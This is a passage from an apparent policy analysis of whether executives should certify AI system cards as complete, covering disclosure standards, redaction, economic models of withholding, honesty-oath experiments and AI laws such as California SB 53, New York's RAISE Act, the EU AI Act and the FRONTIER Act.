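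The card omits two other facts. A tool that monitors how staff and AI agents use the model inside the company failed for nine days, and a trial of whether the model helps novices with laboratory work was unfinished at release.

This table shows which facts each standard would require the card to disclose, with STREAM added as a second kind of list:

| Standard | The 22 and 31 | The 48 | Monitoring failure | Unfinished trial |
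|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Documentation Form | No | No | No | No |
| STREAM checklist | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No half-truths | No | Contested | Contested | Contested |
| Fair presentation | No | Yes | Contested | Yes |
| Complete in all material respects | No | Yes | Contested | Yes |
| True, accurate and complete after reasonable inquiry | Contested | Yes | Contested | Contested |

Four of the standards clearly require the card to include the score of 48. Under the air-permit wording, for example, the 48 is information needed to determine whether a requirement applies, because it is the only score above the threshold. The half-truth rule less clearly requires it. The developer could argue that "the model scored 25 without tools" is a complete statement about one setting. That defence looks weak, because the developer also concludes in the card that the model doesn't need stronger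 safeguards, and leaving out the 48 makes this conclusion misleading.

The developer might be right that the 48 isn't material because no real user would have such good tools, but it can make that argument in the card, next to the score. Replacing the 25 with the average of the four scores would not help, since the average, 31.5, is also below the threshold.

Once the card reports the 48, the scores of 22 and 31 are unlikely to affect anyone's decision about safeguards. STREAM would still require them, because the settings differ in safeguards and tools, and an expert could use the scores to see how much the tools contributed. The air-permit wording is contested because it has no exception for immaterial facts. If a rule for system cards required "all test results", an officer could not certify the card as complete without these two scores, but the officer probably could if the rule required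 only the results that support the conclusion.

Under the half-truth rule, whether the card can leave out the monitoring failure depends on what else it says. If it states that the developer monitors internal use, silence about the nine days could make that statement misleading. If it never discusses monitoring, leaving out the failure is a pure omission, and a reader would have no claim, just as Moab had none against Macquarie.

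Fair presentation depends on the card's scope. A card that covers only the public product might reasonably leave internal use to another document, but one that assesses the risks of internal use could not. Material completeness depends on what the model was doing during those nine days. Running it as a thousand agents with access to the company's code would matter more than having ten employees use it to correct their spelling. If the developer has no records that could settle this, the approach in *TSC v. Northway* suggests resolving the doubt in favour of disclosure.

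The air-permit wording is also open to argument, since an applicant must describe its monitoring devices but the section does not expressly require a history of their breakdowns. It does cover an officer who had never heard of the failure, because a reasonable inquiry would surely include asking whether the monitoring had worked, and an applicant who later learns that it left out a relevant fact must promptly supply it.

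A reasonable regulator who saw the score of 48 on the written test would want to know that the more realistic trial had not finished, so the card needs to say so to be fair or materially complete. The half-truth rule would require this disclosure if the card described the developer's biological testing as finished, but might not if the card said nothing about such trials. Under the air-permit wording, disclosure depends on whether the trial bears on a requirement. The officer would have to disclose that the trial was unfinished if the developer's framework calls for it before release, but the answer is less clear if the trial was optional. STREAM's first version would not help, because it covers benchmarks and not trials with human participants.

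The two lists leave the least room for dispute, but neither would require disclosure of the monitoring failure. The broader standards might, but only after some argument about what the card implied or what a reader needed. It would make sense, then, to use a list for the facts that drafters can foresee and a general duty for the rest, much as the air-permit rule does.

### Withholding dangerous details

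A complete card doesn't have to include dangerous details, such as exactly how the developer raised the model's score to 48. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers leave them out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. A developer that does this loses no points for the omission.

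The air-permit rule also distinguishes publishing information from disclosing it to regulators. A company that claims confidentiality must still give the information to its state regulator, and may have to send a copy to the federal one. Redaction therefore limits who can read the information, but regulators can still judge whether it matters.

The redaction should also show readers what kind of material is missing. One of STREAM's examples is a test question about modifying a pathogen, with a sample answer. It hides the pathogen's name and the method, but labels the cut text as four protocol steps, about 600 words long. Readers can see how demanding the task was without learning how to do it.

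In the invented card, the developer could redact the tools and instructions behind the score of 48 and still print the score. It might object that a high score, even on its own, would attract attackers because they would see that the model is worth the effort. It could then report that one setting exceeded the threshold and give the exact number to an outside body. It should not write "further results redacted" beside the score of 25, because most readers would assume the hidden results were similar.

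### Can anyone define completeness yet?

A developer might reasonably object that no officer can certify a complete account of a model's risks while researchers still disagree about how to measure them. OpenAI's o3 report used a version of a virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 outscored o1 by 44% to 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that OpenAI had stated which format it used and that SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report. It would therefore be unfair to call the report incomplete for not following that recommendation.

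The problem gets harder as models become more capable. Buhl and colleagues write that methods for making AI safety cases are still at an early stage, and that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

But this objection applies mainly to complete testing, and a developer can report completely on imperfect tests. It can publish the scores from four elicitation settings without knowing which setting is right. If experts disagree about the settings, they have more reason to want every score. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a report on badly flawed tests can meet its criteria if an outside expert could discover the flaws by reading it. Medicine and machine learning also adopted reporting standards to deal with problems in their research without first settling every question of method.

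Applying a checklist still requires some judgement. In the comparison of the three 2025 reports, two analysts assessed most of the tests separately, then met with a third to resolve their disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. An officer and a critic could also disagree about whether a card describes elicitation in enough detail, but such disputes are much narrower than one about whether a model is safe.

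A safety case is better than a reporting standard at revealing tests that nobody ran, because the developer has to explain why its evidence is sufficient, and reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. If an important test is missing, part of the argument lacks support, and a careful reviewer should notice. However, Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that some critics think safety cases give false assurance, and they report little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

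Even before researchers agree on the best biology test, an officer could attest that the card includes every result known to the developer that counts against the card's conclusion, and that it names the planned tests the developer skipped or did not finish. This is a more modest claim than that the card gives a complete account of the model's risks, but the officer would still need good records and a serious search through them.

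## How does a signature change the incentive to disclose?

An honest officer can use a completeness standard to decide what to include, but a developer with an embarrassing result also needs a reason to follow the standard. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly by modelling sellers who know more about a product than their buyers do. Their models suggest that a signature can deter a developer from hiding embarrassing results it knows about, but can also give it a reason not to look for them.

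### Why silence should be bad news

In theory, sellers should disclose everything even if no law requires it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the number. The seller can't lie but may say nothing, or something vague. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Buyers assume the worst that fits the seller's words, so the seller does best by giving the true number.

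*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches a similar result for anyone who selects evidence to influence a decision, including a regulated firm reporting to its regulator. Suppose every AI developer runs the same biology test, on which a lower score means a safer model. The developer with the lowest score publishes it. The developer with the next lowest must then publish too, or readers will group it with those that did worse. This continues until only the developer with the highest score has nothing to gain by publishing, and readers can roughly infer its score from its silence.

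Only four of 13 companies published risk results at release in 2025, so some of the argument's assumptions must fail for system cards. If they all held, a ban on lying would be enough to make companies disclose, without a signature.

Grossman's argument assumes that silence costs the seller money. His buyers punish silence because they don't want to pay for an empty box, but a bank that uses a chatbot has little reason to punish a developer for leaving out biology results. The argument also assumes that readers know a danger could exist, since otherwise they wouldn't notice that a card doesn't mention it. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, found that a firm in their model was less likely to disclose a harmful effect when more of its customers were unaware that such effects were possible.

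### When readers can't tell whether there is a result

The argument also assumes that readers know the developer has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold facts that are not trade secrets, and later work built on the idea that outsiders may not know whether a manager has anything to disclose. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, explains that some sellers have no information and can't prove it. A seller with bad news can then keep quiet and pass for one of them. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a quality test that is occasionally inconclusive. A seller with a good result announces it, and a seller with a bad result says nothing, as if the test had been inconclusive.

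A calculation shows how much this weakens the inference from silence. Suppose that 30% of models would fail a certain biology test, that half of developers run it, and that those who run it publish only good results. Of 100 developers, 50 are silent because they never ran the test, and 15 of their models would have failed. Another 15 are silent because they ran it and got a bad result. A reader who sees no result therefore faces 65 silent developers, 30 of which have a dangerous model:

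30 ÷ 65 ≈ 46%

Here, silence raises the reader's estimate of the chance of a bad result only from 30% to 46%, which a developer with a bad result may find tolerable. The estimate would rise to 81% if 90% of developers ran the test, and to 100% if all of them did. Silence becomes more informative as testing becomes more common, even if developers are no more willing to disclose.

A signature could make a claim of ignorance believable. Milgrom's basic model assumes that the buyer can verify statements such as "I have reported everything I know." Readers of a system card cannot verify that, but they would have more reason to believe it if it were signed by an officer who would be penalized for lying. If the company had not run the test, the officer could sign a statement saying so. Readers would then return their estimate of that company's risk to 30%, and would have good reason to suspect a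 company whose officer refused to sign either statement. A signed admission that a test was never run may therefore be nearly as useful to readers as a signed result.

### What hiding a result costs

A signature can encourage disclosure only if the penalty for signing falsely outweighs the benefit of hiding the result. The following numbers are invented, and the unit doesn't matter.

A developer has a bad test result, and keeping it out of the system card is worth 10 to the company. The chance that somebody discovers the omission is 0.1, and the company would then pay a penalty of 50. The expected cost of hiding the result is:

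0.1 × 50 = 5

This is less than 10, so hiding pays. Now suppose that an officer must sign the card and would suffer personally if the omission came to light. The officer's loss isn't the company's loss, but the officer has a say in the decision, so suppose the company weighs it at 80. The expected cost rises to:

0.1 × (50 + 80) = 13

The company now does better by disclosing. But if the chance of discovery is only 0.05, the expected loss from hiding falls to 6.5, and the company again does better by hiding.

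| Who faces a penalty | Total penalty | Chance of discovery | Expected cost of hiding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | Hide |
| Company and officer | 130 | 0.1 | 13 | Disclose |
| Company and officer | 130 | 0.05 | 6.5 | Hide |

Without the personal penalty, the company discloses only if the chance of discovery is above 20%, and the penalty lowers that threshold to about 7.7%. So a signature can make weak enforcement more effective, but it can't replace enforcement, because no penalty would matter if nobody could ever discover the result.

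Attestation may also raise the chance of discovery. A cautious officer will ask subordinates to confirm in writing what they know, and those records make an omission harder to deny later. Sometimes a company's own later disclosure reveals that it withheld something. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider managers who release information after investors learn bad news from another source, to show that the news is not as bad as feared. The release suggests that the managers had the information all along. Readers could draw the same conclusion about a developer that answered an outside tester's alarming finding with a milder result from its own files, dated before the system card.

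The effect of a penalty also depends on who receives it. In the 2015 working version of Dye's paper on penalties, a seller caught withholding information pays buyers a multiple of the amount they overpaid. Raising that multiple can reduce disclosure. Buyers who may be compensated later will pay more for a product whose seller has said nothing, so hiding bad news becomes more profitable. Better detection has the same effect. Both results hold only while the expected penalty is smaller than the gain from hiding. Once it is larger, a seller with bad news prefers to disclose it.

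In the example, the company's own penalty is 5, well below that point, which is 10. A modest increase might backfire if the penalty went to customers as damages. A fine paid to the state, or a ban on the officer holding a similar job, would avoid this problem because neither would compensate customers for the developer's silence. A lawmaker who relies on lawsuits by customers has to make the expected damages exceed the gain.

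### The choice not to test

So far we have assumed that the developer already has the bad result. But it first had to decide whether to run the test, and Dye points out that a seller with a duty to disclose can escape liability either by disclosing whatever it learns or by avoiding learning anything.

Suppose that a test has a 0.3 chance of a bad result and is worth 2 to the developer whatever the result, perhaps because it helps engineers find faults. If only the company faces a penalty, the developer knows that it would hide a bad result, at an expected cost of 5. Before running the test, it therefore expects a cost of:

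0.3 × 5 = 1.5

The test is worth 2, so the developer runs it. Once an officer must sign, hiding becomes too expensive, and the developer would have to disclose a bad result and lose the 10 that silence was worth. The expected cost becomes:

0.3 × 10 = 3

The developer now skips the test, so nobody learns about the problem. Its system card contains no bad result in either case, but without the signature its engineers would have known about the problem and could have worked on it.

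The tests that developers skip are also likely to be the ones readers most need. With these numbers, the developer would still run any test whose chance of a bad result was below 0.2, since the expected cost would be less than 2, but would skip tests that were more likely to find a problem. The incentive to skip would be strongest for tests with little sales value, such as a test of whether the model helps novices make a pathogen.

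A knowledge qualifier such as "to my knowledge" makes the problem worse, because a test that nobody ran can't make the signed statement false. It also weakens the incentive to disclose existing results. If a bad result stays with the testing team and never reaches the officer, the officer's penalty of 80 no longer applies, and the expected loss from hiding the result falls from 13 back to 5, its level without a signature. This can happen without anyone ordering it, because staff may learn that the officer doesn't like to receive bad news in writing.

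Deleting the qualifier would mean officers no longer benefit from ignorance, but it would also punish them for missing facts that no reasonable search could have found. Two other remedies address different parts of the problem.

The law could require the tests themselves. In the example, the test costs the developer 3 and brings a benefit of 2, so skipping it saves only 1. An expected penalty slightly above 1 would be enough to make the developer run the test, whereas the expected penalty for hiding a result had to exceed 10. A missing test is also much easier to notice than a hidden result.

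However, a developer could run a required test badly. If it put so little effort into elicitation that the chance of a bad result fell from 0.3 to 0.05, the expected loss from having to disclose would be only 0.5. The requirement would therefore have to cover how hard the testers try as well as which tests they run. Any list of required tests would also miss dangers its drafters had not foreseen.

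A duty of inquiry is more flexible, and it removes ignorance as a defence, at least for results that someone in the company already has. It is less clear whether reasonable inquiry includes running a new experiment. An officer who asks the biology team for its results and learns that there are none has inquired, but a regulator might think the officer should have asked why. A duty of inquiry therefore works better alongside required tests than as a substitute for them.

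### Side effects in the document itself

A developer that runs its tests and signs its system card can still make the card less useful.

Vague wording is the easiest way to reduce the risk of signing. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is hard to check because "best" is imprecise. A developer could similarly write that its model "performed well on several biology tests" instead of giving a score, because the vague sentence would be harder to prove false. In theory, readers should assume the worst score that fits the words. But this works only if they know that a precise score exists, so the rule should require either the score or a signed statement that there isn't one.

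The opposite tactic is to publish everything, so that readers miss the bad result among the rest. In one version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, and the salesman shows the most favourable ones. Suppose a system card reports 200 results and a busy reader can absorb ten. If the developer chooses the ten for the summary, the reader sees good news even though the card omits nothing. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* models a manager who must disclose news but can choose between a simple form and a complex one that only sophisticated investors understand. In this model, complexity can reduce readers' understanding, but it can also convey more precise information, so length alone is not evidence of bad faith. One way to make the officer answerable for the part people read is to require a signature on a short summary as well, and to require that the summary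 include the results that count most against the developer's conclusion.

An officer may also cut material that no rule requires. Suppose that publishing an optional finding is worth 1 to the developer in goodwill, and that there is a 1% chance that the finding later proves wrong and leads to a penalty. If the penalty is 50, the expected penalty is 0.5 and the developer publishes. Adding the officer's own penalty of 80 raises the expected penalty to 1.3, and the developer leaves the finding out. System cards currently contain a lot of voluntary detail, so this could be a serious loss. A law could reduce it by penalizing only statements that the officer knew were false or made carelessly, so that an honest mistake in an optional section would carry no penalty. Required contents would also set a minimum for the card, but officers would probably still cut some of the optional material.

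Finally, the company could give the job of signing to somebody unimportant. The penalty of 80 in the example represents how much the company cares about the signer's loss, and a company might care much less about a junior compliance manager. If it weighed that person's loss at 10, the expected cost of hiding would be:

0.1 × (50 + 10) = 6

If a junior manager signed instead of a chief executive, the company would still have an incentive to hide information, and the manager would take the blame for a decision they could not have changed. The incentive to hide could also remain when a chief executive signs, if the company promised to reimburse any fine. The law can address the first problem by naming the office that must sign, and the second by forbidding reimbursement.

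Sub-certification, in which subordinates sign statements for the senior signer to rely on, needs a similar limit. It helps an officer who can't personally examine every test. But if the subordinates' signatures excuse the officer completely, they bear the penalty instead. The officer should be able to rely on a subordinate's statement only when there was no reason to doubt it.

### Does signing make people more honest?

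The calculations above include only a signature's effect on penalties. A signature might also appeal to the signer's conscience, and for some years a famous experiment seemed to show how to produce that effect.

*Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) reported three studies in which people who signed a statement of honesty at the top of a form were more honest than people who signed at the bottom. In the first, 101 students solved puzzles for money and then reported their earnings and travel expenses on a mock tax form. Some signed a declaration at the top that the form was correct and complete "to the best of my knowledge and belief", some signed it at the bottom, and the rest saw no declaration. The second, also a laboratory study, had 60 participants. In the third, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported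 their odometer mileage. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 10% further than those who signed at the bottom, which looked like honesty because drivers have a reason to understate their mileage. The idea was cheap and easy to copy, and governments in several countries tried it.

*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new studies with 5,794 participants, which found no benefit from signing first. All five of the original researchers took part. One of the studies, a direct replication of the first laboratory study, had 1,235 participants, about 12 times as many as the original. A further analysis estimated an 88% probability that the effect was negligible in size.

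Kristal and colleagues also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, and they published the data. In August 2021, Data Colada, a blog that examines the evidence behind published research, and a team of anonymous researchers showed that the problem was much worse. The distances driven were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 miles and then stopped, so that as many customers had apparently driven 40,000 miles as 10,000. Nobody seemed to have rounded the new odometer readings, although many customers had rounded the earlier ones. Half of the earlier readings for customers' first cars were in a different font and closely matched the other half. Data Colada concluded that somebody had fabricated the data, but could not tell from the file who. The journal published its *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes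 ethics salient* in September 2021. Two years later, in *Clusterfake*, Data Colada examined the first laboratory study as well.

We can learn little about legal attestation from the failure of this research, because the main comparison was between two groups who both signed, but in different places. Kristal and colleagues explicitly made no claim about signing compared with not signing. Their limited evidence on that question was not encouraging, because the first study in each paper found no difference between people who signed at the bottom, where the signature goes on most official forms, and people who didn't sign at all.

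*Collective Honesty?* (Dunaiev and Khadjavi, 2021) compared people who signed a declaration at the top of a payment form with people who did not. Among individuals, 39% of non-signers claimed to have solved more puzzles than they had, compared with 10% of signers. Among teams of two, the rates were 33% and 5%. The team result is relevant because a system card is a joint product, and people in groups can feel less responsible for a joint lie. But the study had only 127 students, with about 20 individuals or teams in each group. In both comparisons, one more over-report among the signers would have made the difference statistically insignificant at the usual threshold.

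Larger studies of honesty oaths point to a much smaller effect. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found that an oath reduced the odds of dishonest behaviour by roughly a fifth, though in one of its studies the oath increased dishonesty. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* found that, among business students, an oath reduced selfish lies by 70% but had no significant effect on lies that benefited both the liar and the person deceived. An executive may well put an omission in the second group. If they believe that a model is safe and that customers will gain from having it sooner, leaving out one confusing test result might not feel selfish.

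None of these experiments closely resembles an officer signing a system card. The participants mostly reported facts about themselves, which they already knew, so they had nothing to investigate. Dunaiev and Khadjavi's form did not mention detection or punishment. A legal attestation is supposed to give the signer a reason to ask questions and something to lose, and it could do that even if signing had no effect on the signer's conscience. American company accounts since 2002 are better evidence because executives sign them under threat of punishment.

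The experiments are more relevant to a voluntary signature. If a developer put its chief executive's name on the cover of a system card with no penalty for a false statement, the expected cost of hiding a bad result in the example would stay at 5, and any added deterrent would have to come from the executive's conscience. On present evidence, that effect would probably be small.

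## What do AI laws and bills require, and who has to sign?

A developer has more reason to publish a bad test result if a particular officer would face consequences for hiding it. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that required an officer's signature, but the governor vetoed it, and the law the state adopted a year later doesn't require one. The EU AI Act doesn't require an executive to vouch for a system card either. The most detailed federal bill in the United States requires outside reviewers to sign for the completeness of their own reports, but requires no signature from the developer's executives.

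### The signature in California's vetoed bill

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyses the March 2024 version of Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and others that developers could expect to perform about as well. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as the ability to help someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties, or to enable cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. A developer that could rule this out, with a margin for safety, would have had to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury and send the certification, with its reasons, to a new state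 office.

A developer that couldn't rule it out had to adopt safeguards and test the model after training. If the tests were reassuring, the developer could certify that the model was safe and send the state its methods and results. Otherwise it had to certify every year that it was complying with the bill. The chief technology officer, or somebody more senior, had to sign this annual certification and include details of the risks the model might pose.

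An officer could check most of what went into the annual certification, because the company either had the safeguards or didn't. But the first safety determination came before training, so whoever certified it was making a prediction about a model that didn't exist yet.

This made the penalty of perjury easy to attack. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, and a coalition of industry associations opposed the bill, and some start-up investors and founders warned that developers could go to prison because a prediction had turned out wrong. Wiener replied that perjury means lying deliberately, so an honest mistake wouldn't count. He was right about perjury. The March version also excused a good-faith error in the safety determination if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied, though this protection didn't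 cover an unreasonable determination. But people who haven't lied can still fear an investigation, and signing a forecast gives them more to fear than signing finished test results. Opponents would have had a weaker case against a bill that applied the penalty of perjury only to the results.

Amendments in August 2024 removed the penalty of perjury. The annual certification became a "statement of compliance", which the chief technology officer or a more senior officer still had to sign and send to the state's attorney general. The statement also had to describe how the signer had verified compliance, including which materials they had reviewed and which outside parties they had relied on. This was a fairly good duty to inquire, because a regulator can compare a list of documents with what the officer ought to have read, which isn't possible when an officer only claims to have made reasonable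 inquiries.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He did not object to the signature requirement, so his veto is poor evidence about whether a law that includes one could survive.

If the bill had become law, the officer would have vouched for the company's compliance, not for the completeness of a public document. The invented developer's model scored 25 on a biology test in one setting and 48 in another, but its system card included only the 25. An officer could still truthfully have signed the statement of compliance if the company had followed its safety protocol. The state might have learned about the 48 from the description of risks, but readers of the card would not have.

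Under the March version of the bill, the attorney general could have sought fines of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $500 million on that measure, the limits would have been $50 million and $150 million.

### What state laws require now

Wiener's next attempt, Senate Bill 53, became law in September 2025. It forbids frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. The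 law doesn't require an officer's signature.

The attorney general doesn't have to prove that the developer knew its statement was false. A careless developer could still have to pay, because the exception covers a false statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. Suppose an executive approves a card that reports the score of 25 without asking the biology team whether there were other scores. The executive acted in good faith, but a court might well find it unreasonable not to have asked. SB 53 may therefore already contain a weak duty to inquire, though the duty falls on the company and not on any particular person.

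The law, like other bans on misleading statements, does less about a developer that never mentions a subject. Large developers can leave out less, because the report they publish with a new model must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. But since the law only requires summaries, they still have a lot of discretion over which scores to publish.

The penalty is also small compared with the money at stake in a model launch. If hiding a result is worth $20 million, a single $1 million penalty wouldn't deter the developer even if discovery were certain. The developer would need some other reason to disclose, such as the risk of losing customers.

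New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect in its amended form on 1 January 2027. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) divides the Act's duties by audience. For the public, a developer must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model, and a system card can serve as that report.

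The developer must give the regulator confidential summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours (California allows 15 days), or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law explicitly forbids materially false or misleading reports to the regulator.

An official who receives both the public card and the confidential summary can notice if the card leaves out a risk the summary describes. This is a check on withholding that doesn't depend on anyone's signature. But the same company writes both documents, so a result that never left the testing team could easily be missing from both.

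Connecticut's new Senate Bill 5 could matter more to an officer. It requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly report that summarizes all anonymized internal reports of catastrophic risk. As Pao and colleagues point out, investors could later use these reports to argue that a company knew its public account of a risk was false. An officer who had received one would also find it hard to claim ignorance after signing a system card "to my knowledge." The law brings warnings to the people who would sign, which is half of what an attestation is supposed to achieve. But it can't help with a danger that no employee has reported, and it doesn't require officers to share what they read with the public.

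Any disclosure law may also be challenged in court. xAI sued to stop California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality and reliability. Pao and colleagues note that the ruling didn't settle the merits and that xAI is appealing. A law requiring executives to vouch for a document's completeness could presumably face a similar challenge.

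### Incomplete answers in Europe

The EU AI Act directly penalizes incomplete disclosures, but only those made to officials. Under Article 91, the European Commission can request documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. It must specify what it wants and warn the provider about the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Article 101 sets those fines at up to 3% of the provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than under California's law.

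An official can call an answer incomplete here because the request determines what a complete answer contains. If the Commission asks for every biology score in every elicitation setting, an answer without the 48 is incomplete, but if it asks only for the results the developer relied on, the developer could argue that it never relied on the 48. Officials who don't know about a nine-day monitoring failure are also unlikely to ask about it.

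Article 91 also has something like a responsible officer. A company must answer through a person whom the law or its own statutes authorize to represent it. A lawyer may answer instead, but the company remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete. But the company's representative doesn't certify anything, and any fine under Article 101 falls on the company.

The signatories to the EU's code of practice are companies, and by signing it they do not attest to any particular report. They commit to assigning responsibility for systemic risks within the company, including at board level, but no director or executive has to certify that the Safety and Security Model Report is complete.

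### The FRONTIER Act's rule against false impressions

The most detailed U.S. federal proposal is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its five original cosponsors included Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

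The bill divides developers by size. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both measured over three years. For a very large frontier developer, the revenue threshold is $5 billion and the spending threshold is $10 billion. Each group has the duties of the smaller groups and some of its own.

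Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially changed model. The report must describe each catastrophic risk assessment the developer carried out under its framework, the results, and how far it used outside testers. Section 4(e) adds that a developer may not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" about any of these subjects, or convey a false impression of them. Like SB 53, it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

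The words "false impression" cover more than false statements. The rule comes close to requiring fair presentation on the subjects it covers, so a card that reported the 25 without the 48 could violate it.

But the government would have to show that the developer acted knowingly, and the bill doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. The biology team knew about the score of 48, but whoever wrote the card may not have, and the chief executive may never have seen either score. Lawyers could argue for years about whether the company knew. An officer's signature would help even if it didn't make the officer more honest, because the legal question could then be what that officer knew or should have found out.

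A developer might be safer describing a result badly than leaving it out. The bill requires information about each assessment, and the general penalty for violating this part has no knowledge requirement. A developer that omitted a whole assessment could therefore be fined even if the omission was accidental, while a misleading description is punishable only if the developer knew it was misleading. A developer might avoid the stricter rule by treating all four biology scores as one assessment and reporting a single headline result. A regulation could prevent this by defining an assessment or by requiring the score from every setting.

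The monitoring failure is harder to classify. The required subjects don't name internal monitoring, but they include any other step the developer took under its framework for that model. If the developer committed to monitoring in its framework, giving a false impression of that monitoring might violate the rule. Large developers must also send the government summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Section 4(e) doesn't apply to those summaries, but a general federal statute already makes it a crime to lie knowingly and willfully to a government agency.

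The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day that a violation continues counts as a new one. That could make it much larger than California's. Suppose again that hiding a result is worth $20 million, and that the developer has a 10% chance of being caught. If the full penalty built up for 200 days, the expected cost would reach the same amount:

0.1 × 200 × $1 million = $20 million

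The penalties for a misleading system card would eventually outweigh the benefit of hiding information, but a court would first have to agree that the card violates the law again each day it stays online.

The bill is stricter about another document, the post-assessment report. Very large developers must hire an outside body to assess their safety measures and send the government this report within 30 days of each assessment. A "material misrepresentation or omission" in the report can bring the same daily penalty, even if the developer didn't know about it and acted in good faith. The table compares these rules with the Californian and European ones.

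| Rule | What it penalizes | Mental state | Good-faith exception | Maximum civil penalty | Officer's certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | None stated | Yes, if also reasonable | $1 million per violation | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 101 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission | Intent or negligence | None stated | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
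| FRONTIER Act, transparency report | Inaccurate statements and false impressions | Knowledge | Yes, if also reasonable | $1 million per violation per day | No |
| FRONTIER Act, post-assessment report | Material misrepresentations and omissions | None stated | None stated | $1 million per violation per day | No |

The strict rule on omissions applies to the post-assessment report, where a developer has the least opportunity to hide anything, while the more lenient rule applies to the public transparency report, which possibly nobody outside the company can check. The post-assessment report contains a copy of the developer's framework, the assessor's contact details, a summary of the assessor's findings, and the assessor's opinion of the developer's response. The government already has the assessment by then, because the assessor must send it to the government and the developer at the same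 time, so an official could find an omission by comparing the two documents.

### Who signs under the FRONTIER Act

The bill requires signatures only from outsiders. Every large developer must pay for an annual independent audit of whether it follows its framework, and the lead auditor must sign to certify the results. The auditor gets access to staff, systems and unredacted documents, and can't have a financial interest in the developer or receive a fee that depends on the findings.

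Independent verification organizations, the outside bodies that assess very large developers, have to certify more. They must report at least every six months on whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The lead partner, or an equivalent official, must certify that the report "is accurate and does not omit any material information", that the organization was qualified and free from conflicts of interest, and that it followed the regulations. The certification is not limited to what the signer knows.

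An executive might sign this kind of statement about a system card, but the verifier knows much less about the company. The verifier can certify only its own report. If the developer never mentions the score of 48 and the verifier doesn't find it, the verifier's signature won't get it disclosed. The bill partly accounts for this problem by requiring the verifier to describe any material limits on the information it received.

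The verifier would also have little to lose financially. The bill forbids verifiers from knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission, and they can lose their licence if they fail in their duties, but the daily fines in that part of the bill apply to developers. Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless an injured person, or the family of someone who died, showed by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's willful misconduct caused the harm. This immunity might persuade more organizations to do the work, but it also leaves the most demanding certification in the bill with a fairly weak penalty.

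The bill does not require any officer or director of the developer to certify anything. The developer must register with the government and name a primary contact to receive inquiries. The annual audit must examine whether the developer has designated senior staff to carry out its framework and given them enough authority, but those staff do not have to vouch for what the company publishes.

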